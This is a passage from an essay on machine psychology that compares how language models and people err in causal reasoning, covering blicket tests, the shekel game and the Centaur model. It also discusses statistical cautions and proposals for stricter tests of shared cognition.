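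In another task, the models saw pictures of the paths of two balls, A and B, near a gate. To assess whether A made a difference, they judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. People largely agreed with one another. GPT-4V always answered 100. Fuyu's answers were the closest to people's, explaining about 19% of the variation, compared with 70% for the human average.

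These scores are a poor measure of causal reasoning because the models had trouble seeing what was in the pictures. Claude 3 Opus was the best at counting the blocks in a tower, but it was still off by more than one on average. Most models could not say which way the balls were moving, even though the prompt explained the arrows. Fuyu's lead is also suspicious, because it called the white background of every picture pink, probably after reading about a pink gate in the prompt. A model that misreads the scene will disagree with people about causes however well it reasons. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the image-reading models of late 2026.

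### A human bias that models exaggerate

Outside causal reasoning, models exaggerate a human bias in moral dilemmas. People often judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. They found the same difference in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked about not acting instead of acting. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggest that both biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. A leaning towards "no" could also affect answers to GX-Chen and colleagues' true-or-false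 question about object D.

### The tasks side by side

| Task | Human pattern | Model pattern | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a useless medicine | Rate it as somewhat effective | Same direction, size not comparable | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Writing headlines about correlations | Imply a cause in 22% of press releases | Imply a cause in 17.5% to 35.4% of headlines | The same three |
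| Choosing between groups with equally good records | Little or no preference for the larger group | Usually a stronger preference for it | Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Rating events that may be connected | Slightly above "uncertain" | Mostly well above "uncertain" | The same nine |
| Judging a cause in a chain | Rate it higher than a common cause | Small difference, none for GPT-4 at temperature zero | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Luminous Supreme Control |
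| Finding a number rule | Mostly run tests that fit the guess | Same habit, to varying degrees | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Choosing the cause in a story | Pick unusual or rule-breaking events | Weights differ from model to model | Models up to GPT-4 and Claude v1 |
| Judging causes in pictures | Agree moderately or strongly with one another | Weak match or constant answers | Five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus |
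| Moral dilemmas (not causal) | Lean towards inaction | Lean further, and most also favour "no" | Several chat models, including GPT-4o |

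## What shared errors show about how a model thinks

Models and adults make some of the same mistakes about causes, so it is tempting to conclude that they reason in the same way. GX-Chen and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest that models may have inherited "deep-seated reasoning heuristics" from their training data. Much of machine psychology, the practice of giving psychological tests to AI models, relies on a similar argument. It has three premises:

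1. Models and adults make the same errors.
2. A different way of reasoning would probably not produce those errors.
3. Adults make the errors because they reason in a particular way.

If all three are true, models probably reason in that way too.

The evidence that models share adults' errors is mixed. Most of the models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested rejected object D, as adults do, but most of those that Dettki and colleagues tested avoided adults' Markov violations. It is also unclear whether adults reject D because of a strong prior or a narrow search, so even a model that matched them perfectly could be doing either. But most of the dispute is about whether a different way of reasoning could produce the same errors.

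### Why errors can reveal a process

Psychologists can't observe reasoning directly in people either. They infer it from answers, and wrong answers are often more useful than right ones, because every sound method gives the right answer but only a few faulty methods give the same wrong one. If a child writes that 52 − 17 is 45, the child may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If the same child then writes that 83 − 26 is 63, a teacher can be fairly sure that the child is using this method.

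Matching answers are stronger evidence that a model and an adult share a process when a different process would be less likely to produce the same answers. Suppose they give the same answer to a true-or-false question, and a model with a different process would have given that answer half the time. The match at most doubles the odds that they share a process. Suppose instead that they give the same wrong answers to five unrelated questions, each with four equally tempting wrong answers. A model that erred for other reasons would match the adult on all five only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 times, so the match could raise the odds about a thousandfold.

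By this standard, the true-or-false question about D is a weak test. Errors by a single model on several unrelated tasks would be better evidence. GPT-4o, which has been tested on more of these tasks than most models, makes some of the same errors as adults but not the Markov violations.

### The same answers from different processes

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong process that predicts people well. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For 50 rounds, the first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds switch without warning. Suppose someone picks the first machine for 53 rounds, notices the change and picks the second for the remaining 47. A rule that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, although it doesn't use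 the payouts. If the rule plays the game by itself, it never changes machines.

Defenders of machine psychology can reply that this only calls for better tests. Letting the rule play by itself exposes it immediately. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a related argument about computer vision that Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made in 2023. Because neural networks recognise objects about as well as people do, many researchers supposed that they do it in the same way. Bowers and colleagues called for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

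*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who infer human-like thought from human-like behaviour are assuming functionalism and should defend that assumption. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental process is what it does, not what it is made of. But even a functionalist need not accept the inference. The slot-machine rule and the human player can make nearly the same choices even though only one of them responds to payouts, which is a difference in what they do.

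A process that differs from a person's may still count as reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it works differently from a person. For example, a model with a general method for adding can add even if no person uses that method, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums can't, because it fails on new numbers. The objection that models use a different process counts against the claim that they reason as adults do, but leaves open whether they reason.

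GX-Chen and colleagues caution against inferring that models and people use identical mechanisms, and say only that the two may have "overlapping capabilities". Citing Michael Frank's 2023 article *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, they add that strong conclusions about mechanisms would require models with human-like senses, a body and a human-like course of development. That requirement seems too strict for a claim about a single task. A model without a body could still combine a prior with new evidence as an adult does, and researchers could test for that without deciding how closely its mind resembles a person's in general.

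### When the format causes the error

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they could do under ideal conditions. A student might pass an exam by cheating, for example, or panic and fail despite knowing the subject well. Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers now apply it unevenly to models, often warning that a high score may not reflect real ability but rarely considering that a low score may hide it.

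Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the grammar of sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

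The question about D may have a similar problem, because models such as GPT-4o had to answer it without writing out any reasoning. According to theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite, models with the standard design cannot solve many multi-step problems unless they write out intermediate steps. If GPT-4o rejects D because of this limit, it makes the adults' error for a different reason.

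A researcher could too easily blame the format for every failure. Excusing only people's failures would also be unfair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against this double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation," or judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher who blames the format should say which feature caused the error and show that changing it changes the result, as Lampinen did. For D, one could let GPT-4o reason in writing before it answers.

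### Experiments that models may have read about

A model may also answer like a person because its training data described the experiment. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) compared a famous game with a more obscure one. In the famous game, the beauty contest, players choose numbers, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as many steps ahead as people in this game.

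In the obscure game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, which would pay 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical player asked for 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and every model's answers differed significantly from people's.

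They then asked each model 100 times for the instructions of both games. The models recalled the beauty contest correctly 75% to 100% of the time. For the shekel game, only Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded, in 2.9% of its attempts. This fits the idea that the models had done well in the beauty contest by remembering it, though the games differ in other ways.

Another study shows more directly that reading about an experiment can make a model's answers more human-like. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the article that introduced the shekel game, the models' answers moved closer to people's. When they trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons in that article, its answers became statistically indistinguishable from people's. Neither result suggests that the models had started to reason like the original players.

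Models may also have read about blicket tests, as LaMDA evidently had. The written version by GX-Chen and colleagues keeps the word "blicket" and almost all the events of the published experiment. An article about that experiment reports both that adults usually reject D and that the AND training supports accepting it, so a model could have learned either answer from it. Renaming the objects would help only a little, because the sequence of events would still be recognisable. A better check would change the events, for example by using five objects and a machine that needs three of them.

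### A thousand runs are not a thousand people

Gao and colleagues compared 1,000 runs of each model with 108 people. Every run of a model uses the same network and the same training, while each person brings a different history to the game, so the 1,000 runs don't amount to a larger sample than the 108 people. Some models asked for the same number of shekels in more than 98% of runs.

Statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another:

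effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of one model. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 runs of one model provide about as much evidence about models in general as ten independent observations, and so would a million runs.

The number of models tested matters more for such a claim than the number of runs. GX-Chen and colleagues put the question about D to eight models from five developers, including two each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. These models are not fully independent, because some share a developer and models from different developers learn from much of the same text. For the main game, the researchers ran at least 16 trials for each combination of model, prompt and system message. Their error bars show the variation between those trials, not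 how much the result would vary with other models.

Researchers making a claim about one model can reasonably run it many times, but they should also vary the wording. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English, while GPT-3.5 gave more answers of intermediate depth in Chinese. A thousand runs in English alone would have given a precise estimate but missed both effects. Dettki and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so the useful variation in their study comes from different stories and prompts.

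Averages can also hide differences between individuals. A quarter of the Berkeley adults called D a blicket after AND training. Perhaps that quarter had learned the rule and the others had not, or perhaps most were unsure and leaned towards "no". If a model answered "true" in a quarter of its runs, it would match the average, but we wouldn't know which kind of adult it resembled.

Namazova and colleagues found this problem in Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They had it play the slot-machine game by itself 32 times. On average, it moved slightly away from the first machine after the odds changed, which looks like weak learning. But in some runs it picked the first machine every time, and in others it seemed to switch at random, so the average described neither pattern.

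Researchers can deal with this by comparing whole distributions of behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) did this for its model, Centaur, in a two-stage game. Some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, some work out which choice leads where, and some do both. Centaur's runs included all three types, as the human data did, which is better evidence of a resemblance than a matching average.

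### Written reasons and internal activity

In the shekel game, for example, GPT-4's written explanation didn't fit its behaviour. It said it asked for 19 shekels to avoid losses. Gao and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which asking for any amount from 11 to 19 carries the same fixed loss. A player held back only by fear of losses should ask for less in that version, but GPT-4's answers didn't change.

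GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stechly and others in which a model could write incorrect steps and still give a correct final answer. But Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that models do use the steps they write. These findings are compatible because written steps can help a model produce an answer without accurately describing how it reached that answer.

Researchers can test whether a reasoning step affects a model's answer by editing that step. For instance, they could correct GPT-4o's false statement that object 2 had lit the machine alone, then let the model continue. If it then correctly called object 5 a blicket too, the misreading probably caused the error. If its answer stayed the same, the explanation was probably a rationalisation.

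Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out why a model failed is to look inside it. They describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The network developed a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it and lowered the network's test scores until further training removed those answers. A language model might likewise represent an AND rule correctly after training and still reject D because some other process overrides the rule.

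Researchers could look for this in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3, whose internal values anyone can inspect. They would first have to find a pattern of activity that distinguishes AND training from OR training. Because a network can contain such a pattern without using it, they would also have to alter the pattern and check whether the answer about D changed. If it did, they would have found how the model reaches its answer, but they would still need evidence that adults reach theirs in a similar way.

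### Can models stand in for human participants?

If models reasoned as people do, psychologists could experiment on models and save the cost of recruiting people. They might also do this if models gave the same answers for different reasons. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to build a model that could replace people in experiments. Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on text versions of 160 experiments, which included 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

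They scored Centaur by the probability it gave to each choice that a person actually made. Their measure is the average negative logarithm of that probability, which is easier to read when converted back into a typical probability:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
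| A slot-machine game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The logic result is less impressive than it looks. The logic questions are based on a law school entrance test that gives five options per question. If the logic questions also had five options, random guessing would score 20%.

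Critics have focused on how Centaur plays when it isn't following a person's record. In a game with two slot machines, people explore more when they have many choices left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing by itself, scored about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it chose the better machine during the game and found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left, so a similar score can come from a different pattern of play. In a card-sorting game that Centaur had not trained on, it made far more errors than people. Namazova and colleagues' test with the changing odds is weaker evidence, because the "human" behaviour there came from a simple simulated learner.

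Some of Centaur's successes are also beyond what any person could do. Most people can repeat about seven digits from memory. Bowers (2025) reports that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly and could respond accurately in a thousandth of a second when asked to. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that such a model has none of the basic limits of human thought, and that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think.

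Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from four of the tasks that Centaur predicts best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two with only the sequence of key presses. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always output "J", Centaur continued to predict what the participants had really done. They conclude that it relies on statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

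The results with key presses alone support the first part of that conclusion, since earlier choices clearly carry a lot of information about later ones. The "J" test is less convincing because the record after the instruction to press J showed a participant who often pressed other keys, so a good predictor should have concluded that this person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did best with the full text on every task, so the instructions made some difference. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, said that a test of four tasks does not refute the wider research programme but is enough "to shift the burden of proof".

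Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that many of the original experiments used pictures and timed responses, while Centaur read a written description. Nobody had given the written version to people, so some differences between Centaur and people could come from the materials. They also argue that Centaur could learn to predict impossible behaviour, such as better memory for longer lists, if the training data contained it, whereas a psychological theory is supposed to rule such behaviour out.

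The best recent defence comes from Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of Centaur's creators and one of its critics. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, they used Centaur to search for theories of how people choose between two products. Their automated system began with two simple theories, designed experiments for which the theories predicted different choices, gave those experiments to Centaur and rewrote whichever theory predicted Centaur's choices worse. It ran this cycle 25 times without any human data. The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with people.

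| Theory | Mean squared error on human choices | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Better theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Other theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Decide by the most reliable feature that differs | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Count the features on which each product wins | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Theories found with people | 0.018 | 13 points |

The theories found with people had an advantage, because the system had developed them from those same ten experiments. The close result therefore suggests that Centaur can help in the early stages of research. Jagadish and colleagues explain that a stand-in in this role only has to get right the differences that separate one theory from another, even if it doesn't behave exactly like a person. They tested one kind of choice, close to Centaur's training data, in a single run of the search. They recommend returning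 to human participants when the competing theories start to make similar predictions or when the experiments become unlike the training data.

Their success depends on Centaur making useful predictions, whether or not it thinks like a person. Gao and colleagues show how easily predictions can fail in other settings. Centaur's answers in the shekel game were varied but still differed from people's. Giving ordinary models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real people didn't make their answers more human-like either. When the prompt contained sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the human answers matched the human distribution, and a researcher who already has those answers doesn't need a model to simulate them.

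### Practical risks of getting it wrong

People who believe that models reason like humans may overestimate how well human remedies work on them. Remedies for confirmation bias, for example, mainly helped models that reason before answering. When Gao and colleagues told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, the largest models hardly changed, while Llama 2 7B moved towards depths of reasoning that people rarely show.

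The opposite mistake is to trust a model because it lacks a well-known human bias. A company that screened GPT-4o for Markov violations would have found none and missed its trouble with AND rules. Dettki and colleagues warn that following the stated causes strictly can also mislead. If a patient's notes list two possible causes of a fever and a test rules one out, a strict model will be almost certain of the other, even though the fever may have a cause the notes don't mention.

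Some errors are easy to miss because we don't expect people to make them. In the shekel game, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes wrote that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more*. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, when the answer is 20. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. But a checklist of human biases would not have caught these errors, and a reviewer who assumes that a model reads instructions as a person does may not look for them.

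Whether errors are shared also matters when a person and a model check each other's work. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss one diagnosis in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same diagnosis about once in a hundred cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss it once in ten, and the second opinion adds nothing. So for checking work, a model that makes different mistakes from people is more useful than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

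### What a claim of shared psychology should have to pass

Researchers should first give people and models the same task. For the question about D, adults should read the same transcript as the models, with the same instructions and number of training rounds, and both groups should be allowed to think before answering. Both should also say which objects they would use to start the machine. If adults who read the transcript accepted D much more often than adults who watched the blocks, the existing comparison would be unreliable.

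Researchers should use new materials, changing the events as well as the names. They should also ask the model to describe the original experiment, though a failure to recall it doesn't prove that the experiment was missing from the training data. Finally, they should give the same model several tasks on which human errors supposedly have a common cause. For example, if a strong expectation of single causes explains the adult answer about D, people and models with that expectation should also be slower to suspect a second cause in stories about illness or broken appliances.

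Similar scores are not enough, because a model and a person can make equally many errors on different questions. Suppose both answer 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

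If they actually agree on 84% of the questions, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Unrelated errors would give 0 and identical answers would give 1. The kappa between two people is the right comparison for this result, since people don't all make the same errors either.

The most demanding test is to change something that should affect the supposed process and see whether people and models respond alike. Gao and colleagues did this with a version of the shekel game that makes asking for 20 more attractive. People chose 19 more often and reasoned fewer steps ahead, but none of four models responded the same way. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers, and GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12. Claude 3 Sonnet also chose 19 more often, but its average depth of reasoning increased.

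A similar experiment could distinguish between the explanations for the answer about D. Researchers could tell some adults and models that some machines need two blickets, and tell others that half of all machines do. If a learner rejects D because it never considered an AND rule, the first message should work almost as well as the second. If it rejects D because it considers AND rules rare, the second message should have a much larger effect. If adults respond mainly to the second message and models respond equally to both, they would be making the same error for different reasons.
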